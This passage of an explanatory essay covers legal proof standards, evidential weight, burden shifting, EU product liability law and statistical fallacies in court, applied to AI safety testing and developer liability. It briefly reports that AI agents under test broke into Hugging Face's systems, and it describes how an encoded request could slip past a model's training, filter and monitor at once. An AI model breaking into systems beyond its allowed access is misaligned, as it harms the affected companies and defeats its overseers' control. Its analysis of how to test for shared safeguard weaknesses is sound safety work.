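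Allen's version of the criminal standard would work better here. The developer would have to rule out every plausible account in which the model causes a disaster, just as a prosecutor must rule out every plausible account in which the defendant is innocent. The critic could then stop the release with a plausible account, even if it was much less likely than the developer's. The reviewer would still need a probability threshold below which she could dismiss an account as implausible.

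## How complete must the evidence be, and who must supply it?

A probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. One reviewer might put a model's chance of being dangerous at 5% after a year of tests, and another might reach the same figure in an afternoon. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a claim's probability from the weight of the evidence, which is how much of the relevant evidence the probability rests on. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way it adds to the weight.

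Keynes illustrated the idea with two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing a white ball is 50% from either urn, but the figure for the known urn has more weight behind it. After three white draws in a row, with each ball put back, the chance that the next ball is white is still 50% for the known urn. For the unknown urn it rises to about 80%, if every mixture was equally likely at the start.

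Philosophers call a probability resilient if further evidence would hardly change it, an idea that Brian Skyrms developed in the 1970s. Resilience is a useful measure of the weight of evidence, but a probability based on a lot of evidence may still not be resilient. For example, a murder file may run to thousands of pages while one DNA sample that would settle the case remains untested.

### Does weight matter once the evidence is in?

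L. Jonathan Cohen brought weight into the theory of legal proof. He modelled proof on experiments such as Karl von Frisch's work with honeybees, which varied one circumstance after another to check that the bees were responding to colour. On this view, a claim gains support by surviving different kinds of test. The headcount in Cohen's rodeo case doesn't test whether any particular spectator got in without paying.

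Alex Stein went further in *Foundations of Evidence Law* (2005), arguing that a court shouldn't make a finding against someone unless the evidence concerns that person's own case and has survived every practicable test. Dale Nance gives weight a more modest role in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016). He argues that jurors should decide based on the probabilities, while the judge makes sure the parties have supplied the evidence they reasonably could.

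Nance's division of labour fits a common objection, which is that weight matters only for deciding whether to gather more evidence. In the earlier release example, a 0.5% chance of danger was below the 1% threshold, and releasing the model had an expected loss of about 0.5 units. If another test would settle the question, the reviewer should run it first, as long as the combined loss from the test and the delay is smaller than that expected loss. If no further test is possible, she should release the model however incomplete the evidence is.

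The objection holds for a reviewer who runs her own investigation, but it is less convincing when the party that wants a favourable decision also chooses the evidence. If a developer runs twenty tests and submits the twelve with the best results, a probability based on those twelve will be too optimistic, and the reviewer can't trust it until she knows what was left out.

### No failures in ten trials, or in a thousand

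Suppose testers run a model n times and see no failures. Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
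| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

For more than about thirty trials, 3 divided by the number of trials is a good approximation. The observed failure rate is zero in every row, and only the weight of the evidence differs. A developer that reports "no failures" without the number of trials omits the more informative figure.

The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 26%, there would be less than a 5% chance of ten clean trials. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 26%. To get that kind of probability from the result, a reviewer also needs a starting probability, as in the earlier calculations with odds.

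The bound also depends on how the testers ran the trials. Suppose they produced 1,000 prompts by rewording ten questions a hundred times each, and the model treats every version of a question the same way. They have in effect run only ten trials, and the bound is 26%, not 0.3%. If instead the grading software misses half of the failures, the bound doubles from 0.3% to about 0.6%.

More trials of the same kind cannot show how a model behaves in conditions that the test left out. A thousand clean conversations in English give no bound on what the model does in another language, on a task that lasts two days, or after an update. This is why Cohen cared about varying the circumstances. Ten thousand more English conversations would lower the calculated bound but add almost nothing to the case for giving the model access to a bank's computers.

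### When someone withholds or destroys evidence

Courts have long had a remedy against parties who withhold evidence, called an adverse inference. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice removed the stones and returned the empty socket. When the boy sued, nobody could say what the stones were worth. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should "presume the strongest against him" and value the stones as if they were of the finest quality.

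Probability also supports the inference. Suppose developers with bad test results withhold them 90% of the time, and developers with good results withhold them 30% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Withholding is then three times as likely if the results are bad, so a reviewer who thought good and bad results equally likely should raise the chance of bad results to 75%. If nearly every developer withheld its results as a matter of policy, a reviewer could infer almost nothing from silence. A regulator could still penalise silence, but the purpose would be to make developers disclose their results.

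Courts also punish parties who destroy evidence. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2004), a sex discrimination case, bank employees deleted relevant emails after lawyers told them to keep everything. The judge allowed the jury to infer that the emails would have hurt the bank, and the jury awarded Laura Zubulake about $29 million. Since 2015, the federal rules have allowed this inference only against parties who destroyed electronic records to deprive the other side of them. If a party was only careless, the judge may do no more than repair the damage to the other side's case, for example by letting that side tell the jury about the loss.

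In general, the American duty to preserve evidence begins when a party should expect a lawsuit. It doesn't require anyone to create evidence. A developer that never tested for a danger, or never recorded what its model was doing, has not destroyed evidence.

### Making the defendant explain

Sometimes the victim of an accident can't know what went wrong. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse in Liverpool onto a man in the street. The man had no evidence of how it happened, so the trial judge dismissed his claim. The appeal judges disagreed. They reasoned that barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless, so the warehouse's owner had to offer another explanation. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In most American states it allows the jury to infer carelessness, and in some it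 shifts a burden to the defendant.

California's Supreme Court extended the doctrine in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with a shoulder injury that left him partly paralysed. Because he had been unconscious, he couldn't say which of several doctors and nurses had caused it. The court held that everyone who had been in charge of him had to explain what they did, because otherwise a group of professionals could defeat a claim by keeping quiet. The difficulty is that some of them may have been blameless and seen nothing.

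An accident is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful people rarely have the same accident. Suppose hospital staff handle 1 unconscious patient in 100 carelessly, and this injures 1 in 100 of those patients. Careful handling injures 1 in 100,000. Among a million patients, carelessness causes 100 injuries and careful handling causes about 10, so the probability that carelessness caused a given injury is 91%. If careful handling injured 1 patient in 5,000, it would cause about 198 injuries, and that probability would fall to 34%.

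AI systems are often closer to the 34% case, because a developer can take every known precaution and still have a model that sometimes fails. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would make developers pay for the damage however careful they were, as American law does with people who blast with dynamite. He admits that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical harm and not to stolen data. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that courts are reluctant to extend it to new activities. Even if they extended it to AI, a victim would have to show whose model caused the damage.

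### When nobody can tell who caused the harm

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired it, and the preponderance standard requires more than 50%, so the victim would have lost against both. California's Supreme Court instead required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable. The court mentioned that defendants usually have better access to the evidence, but these two seem to have known no more than the victim. The stronger reason for shifting the burden of proof was that both hunters had been careless and the victim hadn't.

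*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) extended the idea to a whole industry. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and after so many years she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. The dissenting judges objected that a company might pay for an injury it hadn't caused. New York's highest court later refused to excuse even a company that could prove it hadn't made the pills the plaintiff's mother took.

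In the earlier example, a criminal used an unidentified chatbot to plan a cyberattack, and one company had 80% of the market. Under the rule in *Sindell*, the victim could recover 80% of her losses from that company, instead of all or nothing. But *Sindell* concerned DES, which was the same drug whoever made it. Chatbots differ a great deal in their safeguards, so charging developers by market share would make a careful company pay as much per user as a reckless one.

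*Summers* may be the better model where a victim can show that two developers were both careless and that the attacker used one of their models. Unlike the hunters, developers can keep records that show whether their model was involved. Both would have a reason to keep good logs, because a developer could use them to clear itself and would have to pay damages without them. This logging would cost users some privacy.

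### The cheapest way to get the evidence

In 1997, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier gave an economic account of these rules, treating the burden of proof as a way to get information to the court at the lowest cost. In the simplest version of their model, the evidence is conclusive and either side could present it. The party with the burden presents it only if it is favourable, and otherwise gives up.

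Let x be the chance that the plaintiff's claim is true. If she has the burden, she presents evidence only when the claim is true, so the expected cost is x times her cost of presenting it. If the defendant has the burden, he presents evidence only when the claim is false, so the expected cost is (1 − x) times his cost. The burden should go to the party whose expected cost is lower.

Suppose users claim that a chatbot gave them dangerous instructions, and 30% of these claims are true. A user would have to pay experts $50,000 to reconstruct the conversation, while the developer could retrieve it for $2,000. If only the side that is right produces the evidence, putting the burden on users costs an average of 0.3 × $50,000 = $15,000 per claim, compared with 0.7 × $2,000 = $1,400 for putting it on the developer. If retrieving the conversation cost each side $2,000, the burden should stay with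 users, because the average would be $600 per claim instead of $1,400.

One weakness is that shifting the burden also changes who sues. If claims become almost free to bring, people will bring more false ones. If the share of true claims in this example fell to 3%, placing the burden on users would cost $1,500 per claim and placing it on the developer would cost $1,940, which reverses the answer. The model also assumes that the evidence exists. A defendant who was careful but cannot prove it will lose, which is the complaint of the silent nurse in *Ybarra*.

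### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines several of these methods in one law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, as many summaries still do, but the EU corrected it in May 2026, closing a one-day gap in which neither the old law nor the new one would have applied.

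The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep this order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could matter a lot when the evidence is a million lines of logs.

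Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Refusing disclosure therefore has much the same result as keeping the jewel in *Armory*, and the rule on obvious malfunctions resembles *Byrne*. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

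Suppose an app that uses AI to recommend insulin doses tells a patient to take ten times what she needs, and she ends up in hospital. She shows the court her medical records and a screenshot. The developer refuses to hand over its test results, so the court presumes that the app was defective. An overdose is the kind of harm that such a defect typically causes, so the court also presumes that the defect caused hers. The developer must then show that the app worked properly or that something else made her ill.

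Another presumption applies if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is "likely". According to DataGuidance, she could establish that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption adds little in a country that already uses the preponderance standard. It could matter much more in Germany, where a civil judge must normally be personally convinced of a fact.

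Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most will probably be late. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), about two months before the deadline only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely mainly on the old rules.

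National versions also differ. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive", so ordinary difficulty would be enough. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3 of the directive, which forbids stricter or more lenient national rules unless the directive allows them.

Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and the authorities that monitor product safety. These third parties can refuse in order to protect their own trade secrets, and if they don't disclose evidence, this doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer. The law also lets an independent expert examine source code or training data without the opposing party seeing it, at least at first. This weakens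 the argument that developers can't disclose evidence without giving away their secrets.

### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Both limits would matter in a case like the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face isn't an individual, and OpenAI could argue that a system still under test wasn't yet on the market.

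A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

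Some politicians want it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough. But the Act mostly covers what companies must do before harm happens and doesn't settle what a victim has to prove afterwards.

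The UK is considering a similar change to its product law. *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (Legal 500, 2026) describes a Law Commission proposal to bring software and AI under strict liability, with a final report due in late 2027.

### Developers hold the evidence

In the United States, a developer already owes a general duty of reasonable care to people its models might foreseeably injure. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a victim may struggle to prove that the developer's actions caused the harm. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. In that case nobody will ask the developer to check its logs, though it might be able to.

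Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Putting the burden on the party with better access to the evidence works only if that party examines it.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests that courts could use such records to examine what goal a system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, then trace each of these to the people who built, adapted or used it. This might help when one AI agent launches several others and the last in the chain causes the harm. It would also require detailed logs from every company involved.

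Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers should want to document their safety work. American courts judge care partly by industry standards, so a developer that can show it followed a good one is in a stronger position. But following common practice isn't always enough. In a 1932 case, a court found tugboat owners at fault for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs didn't have them, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could save. The same reasoning could apply to a cheap safety test that no developer runs.

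Records also help plaintiffs, which is the weak point in Kierans and colleagues' argument. If a developer tests for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway, its test records are strong evidence against it. A developer could avoid creating that evidence by not testing, then claim it didn't know about the danger. The EU directive limits this excuse, because the manufacturer has to prove that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, not just that it was unaware of it.

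Missing records are harder to deal with because the directive's disclosure duty covers evidence that the defendant has. A&O Shearman notes that this can include new documents compiled from existing information, but a developer that kept no logs may have nothing to compile. Legislators could require developers to keep certain records and create a presumption of defect when those records are missing. They could also require the evidence before release, as EU chemicals law does under its "no data, no market" rule.

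## How have probabilities misled courts?

A court that has all the relevant evidence can still misread it, especially when an expert states the evidence as a probability. The usual mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were innocent with how likely the defendant is to be innocent, given the evidence. Most dogs have four legs, but most four-legged animals aren't dogs. Bayes' theorem, which comes from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, connects the two probabilities and is the rule behind the earlier calculations with odds. With E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given", its odds form is

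P(guilty | E) / P(innocent | E) = [P(guilty) / P(innocent)] × [P(E | guilty) / P(E | innocent)].

The left side is the odds of guilt after the evidence. The first bracket is the odds before the evidence, and the second is the likelihood ratio. The prosecutor's fallacy is to leave out the first bracket.

Thompson and Schumann named the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). One of them had met a deputy district attorney who believed that if a suspect shares the attacker's blood type, and 10% of people have that type, he is 90% likely to be guilty. But if the other evidence puts the chance of guilt at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the match raises the odds tenfold to 10 to 4, a 71% chance. If the police had picked the suspect at random from 1,000 men, one of whom was guilty, the match would raise the chance of guilt to only about 1%. Defence lawyers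 have used the same faulty reasoning to argue for innocence, according to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025).

In Thompson and Schumann's first experiment, 144 students read about a robbery by a man in a ski mask. A hair in the mask matched the suspect's. Half the students read that there was a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, and 22% of them put the chance of guilt at exactly 98%, as the prosecutor's fallacy implies. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and 4% of them answered 98%. The average estimate of the chance of guilt was 72% in the first group and 53% in the second, although both had the same information.

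Most of the students gave the match too little weight. Applying Bayes' theorem to each student's starting estimate would have given an average of 93%, but their average answer was 63%. In a second experiment, 73 students read two bad arguments about a blood type that 1% of people share. The first was the prosecutor's fallacy. The second was that the match hardly matters because thousands of other people in the city have the same blood type, which Thompson and Schumann call the defense attorney's fallacy. About 29% of the students accepted the first argument and 68% accepted the second. The detective had put the chance of guilt at 10% before the match, which should have raised it to 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%. The students were undergraduates reading short summaries, so real juries may do better. Still, simply telling jurors to distrust statistics could make the defense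 attorney's fallacy more common.

### A yellow car and a blonde ponytail

In 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and stole her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blonde ponytail, and one saw her leave in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who fit the description, but the witnesses had trouble identifying them at trial.

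The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied together. He supplied his own figures: 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. He invited the jury to treat the product, 1 in 12 million, as the chance that the couple were innocent, and the jury convicted them.

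In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned Malcolm's conviction. It found no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the characteristics were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, for example. If all of them did, the 1 in 4 figure for moustaches would add nothing, and the product would be 1 in 3 million.

Even a correct product would show only how rare such couples are. Suppose 3 million couples could have been in the area, and each was equally likely to be guilty before considering the description. The starting odds that the Collinses are guilty are then about 1 to 3 million. Multiplying by 12 million gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of guilt, or an 80% chance. Multiplying by 3 million instead, to correct for the beards, gives even odds. Other evidence, such as Malcolm running out of his back door when the police arrived, could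 raise the probability of guilt, while the chance that the witnesses had misdescribed the robbers would lower it.

The court reached a similar conclusion by calculating the chance that a second couple matched the description. If there are 12 million couples and each has a 1 in 12 million chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is 63% and the chance of two or more is 26%. The witnesses had seen one such couple, so the chance of another is 0.26/0.63, or just over 41%. This figure assumes about 12 million couples, which seems too many for the Los Angeles area. With 3 million, the chance of a second match is about 12%, still far higher than 1 in 12 million.

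### Two cot deaths

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, and prosecutors accused her of murdering both. A paediatrician, Roy Meadow, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. (A cot death is the sudden death of a baby that doctors can't explain.) Meadow used an estimate of 1 in 8,543 for one such death in a non-smoking, fairly affluent family, and the larger figure comes from squaring it:

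(1/8,543)² ≈ 1/73,000,000.

Squaring is valid only if the first death doesn't change the chance of a second. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever caused the first death might well cause another. If a first death made a second ten times as likely, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million.

A jury could also easily misunderstand the figure. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) note in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* that people would naturally call it the probability that the babies died by innocent means. It is then easy to mistake it for the probability that Clark was innocent, which is the prosecutor's fallacy.

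The jury also needed to know how rare double murder was. Two cot deaths in one family are very unlikely, but the consultancy Statistical Consultants Ltd argues that two murders by a mother are even rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that double murders happen in 1 family in 30 million. If double cot deaths happen in 1 family in 7.3 million, they are about four times as common, and a mother who has lost two babies in one of these ways is about 80% likely to be innocent. Even with Meadow's uncorrected figure, the chance of innocence would be 29%. Medical evidence about the two boys could change either percentage substantially.

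The jury convicted Clark in 1999. An appeal court quashed the convictions in 2003, after it emerged that the prosecution's pathologist hadn't disclosed test results suggesting that one of the boys had died naturally.

### A nurse at three hospitals

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, was arrested in 2001 after a child in her care died suddenly. Her hospital searched its records and classed eight more deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious. Investigators then added cases from two other hospitals where she had worked. A criminologist told the court that the chance of so many deaths happening while she was on duty was 1 in 342 million. She received a life sentence (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*).

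The criminologist had worked out a p-value for each hospital and multiplied the three together. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Multiplying p-values exaggerates the evidence even when the tests are independent. A nurse with an ordinary record might have a p-value of about 0.5 at every hospital. After ten hospitals the product would be about 1 in 1,000, although nothing unusual had happened at any of them. For three independent tests, the probability of getting a product of x or less by chance is

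x × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = ln(1/x).

If x is 1 in 342 million, L is about 19.65 and the bracketed term is about 214. The correct probability is therefore about 1 in 1.6 million, if we accept everything else in the calculation.

More seriously, people decided which events were suspicious when they already suspected de Berk. In a hypothetical ward, a nurse works a third of the shifts, and 10 of the year's 30 deaths happen on them, as we would expect. Reviewers who know when she was on duty call 8 of her 10 deaths suspicious, but only 2 of the other 20. She was therefore present at 8 of the 10 "suspicious" deaths. Someone who works a third of the shifts would have about a 1 in 300 chance of being present at 8 or more, but here the pattern comes from how the reviewers classified the deaths.

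Green and colleagues report that the true probability in de Berk's case may have been as high as 1 in 25. Independent experts also found innocent explanations for why so many of her patients had died, but only after her conviction. She was a conscientious nurse who took on difficult work, and a management decision had sent more babies with genetic defects to her ward. The judges had asked her for an explanation at trial, and she couldn't give one. A Dutch court acquitted her in 2010.

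### Clusters of deaths

Green and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians. The Society's summary, *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical "murder" cases*, traces the Society's interest in such evidence to its complaint to the Lord Chancellor about the Clark case.

Surprising clusters happen by chance. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a more than 93% chance that at least one day will have eight or more, although the chance for any particular day is below 1%. There are millions of doctors and nurses, so a 1-in-10-million coincidence will probably happen to one of them eventually. If investigators start with whoever has the strangest record, they may simply find the person it happened to.

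Medical murderers are also very rare. Suppose 1 nurse in 5 million is a serial killer, and a cluster of deaths is a million times as likely if the nurse is a killer as by chance. The odds of guilt are then 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. The true rate of medical murderers is uncertain because nobody can count killers who were never caught. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted of 15 murders in 2000, may have killed as many as 250 patients.

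Green and colleagues treat a cluster as a reason to look for other evidence, such as the altered wills and medical records in Shipman's case. If a thorough search finds nothing, that should count in the suspect's favour. They also recommend that investigators consult qualified statisticians and that experts classify deaths without knowing who was on duty. Blinding graders in the same way would help with AI tests, where people could grade a model's answers without knowing which model wrote them.

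The case of Lucy Letby, an English nurse convicted of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others, raises similar questions. In *What if Lucy Letby is innocent?*, Hughes sets out both sides. Prosecutors treated notes in which she wrote "I AM EVIL I DID THIS" as a confession, while her defence said they expressed her anguish at being under suspicion. An international panel of neonatal experts later concluded that natural causes or poor care could explain every death and collapse, and statisticians have questioned the use of shift data at her trial.

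Lucy Letby's convictions stand, and the Court of Appeal has refused her permission to appeal. A public inquiry reported in September 2026 a "complete failure at all levels" to protect babies at the hospital, according to CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented*. Letby's lawyers have applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the appeal courts if there is a "real possibility" that the conviction would be overturned. The Commission was still considering the application in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* describes a further dispute that month over whether the defence should have been told of restrictions on a prosecution expert's clinical work. The Royal Statistical Society takes no position on individual cases in *RSS opinion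 in BMJ*, its 2026 note on medical misconduct.

### What does a passed test prove about an AI model?

Suppose 10% of the AI models that developers submit to a regulator are unsafe. An unsafe model passes the regulator's test half the time, and a safe one passes 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, we would expect these results:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models | 50 | 50 | 100 |
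| Safe models | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| All models | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

A pass nearly halves the chance that a model is unsafe, from 10% to 50/905, or about 5.5%. The odds form gives the same answer, because the odds that the model is unsafe start at 1 to 9 and a pass multiplies them by 0.5/0.95.

The prosecutor's fallacy would matter more for a model that fails. Only 5% of safe models fail, so a careless reviewer might conclude that a failing model is 95% likely to be unsafe. The correct figure is 50/95, or about 53%. The starting odds also matter for a model that passes. If half of all submitted models were unsafe, a model that passed would still have a 34% chance of being unsafe.

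Four passes on equally good, independent tests would lower the original 10% to about 0.8%, but the drop would be much smaller if the same unsafe models passed every test.

### Three safeguards with one weakness

Developers often rely on several safeguards at once. Suppose a model has training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a monitor that flags suspicious users. Each fails for 1 harmful request in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together for

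1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 request in a million.

Multiplying probabilities could make a well-supported claim look too weak in the conjunction paradox, but here it can make a dangerous system look too safe. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 harmful requests is written in a code that none of the three safeguards can read. All three then fail together on at least 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, a thousand times the rate calculated by assuming that they fail independently. Adding a fourth safeguard that couldn't read the code either wouldn't help, however well it handled other requests.

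Testers can look for a shared weakness by counting how often the safeguards fail together. In 10,000 harmful requests, each safeguard would fail about 100 times whether or not they shared a weakness. If the failures were independent, testers would almost certainly never see all three safeguards fail on the same request, but with the shared weakness they would see this about ten times. They would see these joint failures only if their requests included the code, and attackers who discovered the code would use it every time.

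## How can non-experts judge disputed science?

Expert witnesses made the statistical mistakes in the Collins, Clark and de Berk cases, and the trial courts failed to correct them. American courts try to prevent such mistakes by having the judge check an expert's methods before the jury hears the testimony. But few judges have scientific training, so they need a test of good science that a non-expert can apply.

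### Frye, Daubert, Joiner and Kumho Tire

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted to call an expert who had given him an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) a federal appeals court agreed. It held that a scientific method must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". A judge who applies this test has to find out what the relevant scientists think of the method, but doesn't have to assess the science. The test keeps out sound methods that are new. It can also let in bad methods if the judge defines the field as the people who practise them. Lie detectors, for example, would pass if the field were lie-detector examiners.

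California, New York and several other states still use versions of *Frye*. The U.S. Supreme Court replaced it in the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), one of the lawsuits over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had found no link between the drug and birth defects. The plaintiffs' experts relied on animal tests, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier studies. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and suggested five questions:

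- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how people carry it out?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Chief Justice William Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* no longer applied but doubted that judges could evaluate disputed science. He said he was "at a loss" over falsifiability, the idea that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could prove it wrong. He suspected that other federal judges would be too.

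*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned whether experts' data supported their conclusions. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses, and four studies of workers, none of which clearly tied PCBs to lung cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts because there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and their opinion. It also held that an appeals court may reverse such a ruling only if the trial judge abused her discretion, so two judges can disagree about the same expert and both rulings can stand.

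*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's role to experts who rely on experience. A tyre blew out on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the family's expert examined the tyre by eye and hand. His rule was that a defect had probably caused the failure if the tyre showed fewer than two of four signs of misuse. This tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, and nobody showed that other experts used his rule. The Court said judges could apply the *Daubert* questions flexibly, and upheld the decision to exclude his testimony. Much AI testing consists of skilled people trying to make a model misbehave, so their conclusions may resemble the tyre expert's more than the result of a controlled experiment.

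### Persuading the judge first

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the main requirements from these cases. An expert must base testimony on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has also explicitly required the party offering the expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements.

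The Supreme Court had adopted that standard for admissibility in 1987. But according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), it wasn't in the text of the rule, and many courts treated the requirements as questions for the jury. A judge who thought an expert had too little data might let him testify anyway and leave the jury to decide how much that mattered. Under the amended rule, a judge who sees a 45% chance that a method is reliable must exclude the expert's testimony, while at 55% the jury hears it but may still disbelieve him.

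When a regulator makes a decision about an AI model, the same specialists would check a test's methods and weigh its results. With no jury to protect, they could give a weak test little weight instead of excluding it. Requirements like those in Rule 702 would still help them decide how much weight a test deserves.

### Can judges apply the test?

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues tested Rehnquist's doubt in *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), a survey of 400 state trial judges. Most judges welcomed the gatekeeping role. About 82% clearly understood general acceptance and 71% peer review, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% error rates. The judges also gave general acceptance the most weight, so many courts that had formally adopted *Daubert* may still have been applying something like *Frye* in practice.

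The researchers classed some of the other judges' answers as showing doubtful understanding rather than as plainly wrong. A judge who can't explain a term in an interview may also do better after reading arguments from both sides. An experiment by Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) is more worrying because it examined decisions. They asked 144 Florida judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a case about a hostile workplace. Some judges read about a sound study and others about a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made little difference to their decisions.

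### When nobody has done the research

Critics of strict gatekeeping argue that it rewards ignorance. If nobody has studied a chemical, an injured person's expert has little to rely on, so the judge excludes the expert's testimony and the manufacturer wins without showing that the chemical is safe. The manufacturer is often best placed to do the research, but strict gatekeeping gives it a reason not to. The law professor Wendy Wagner made this argument about toxic products in 1997.

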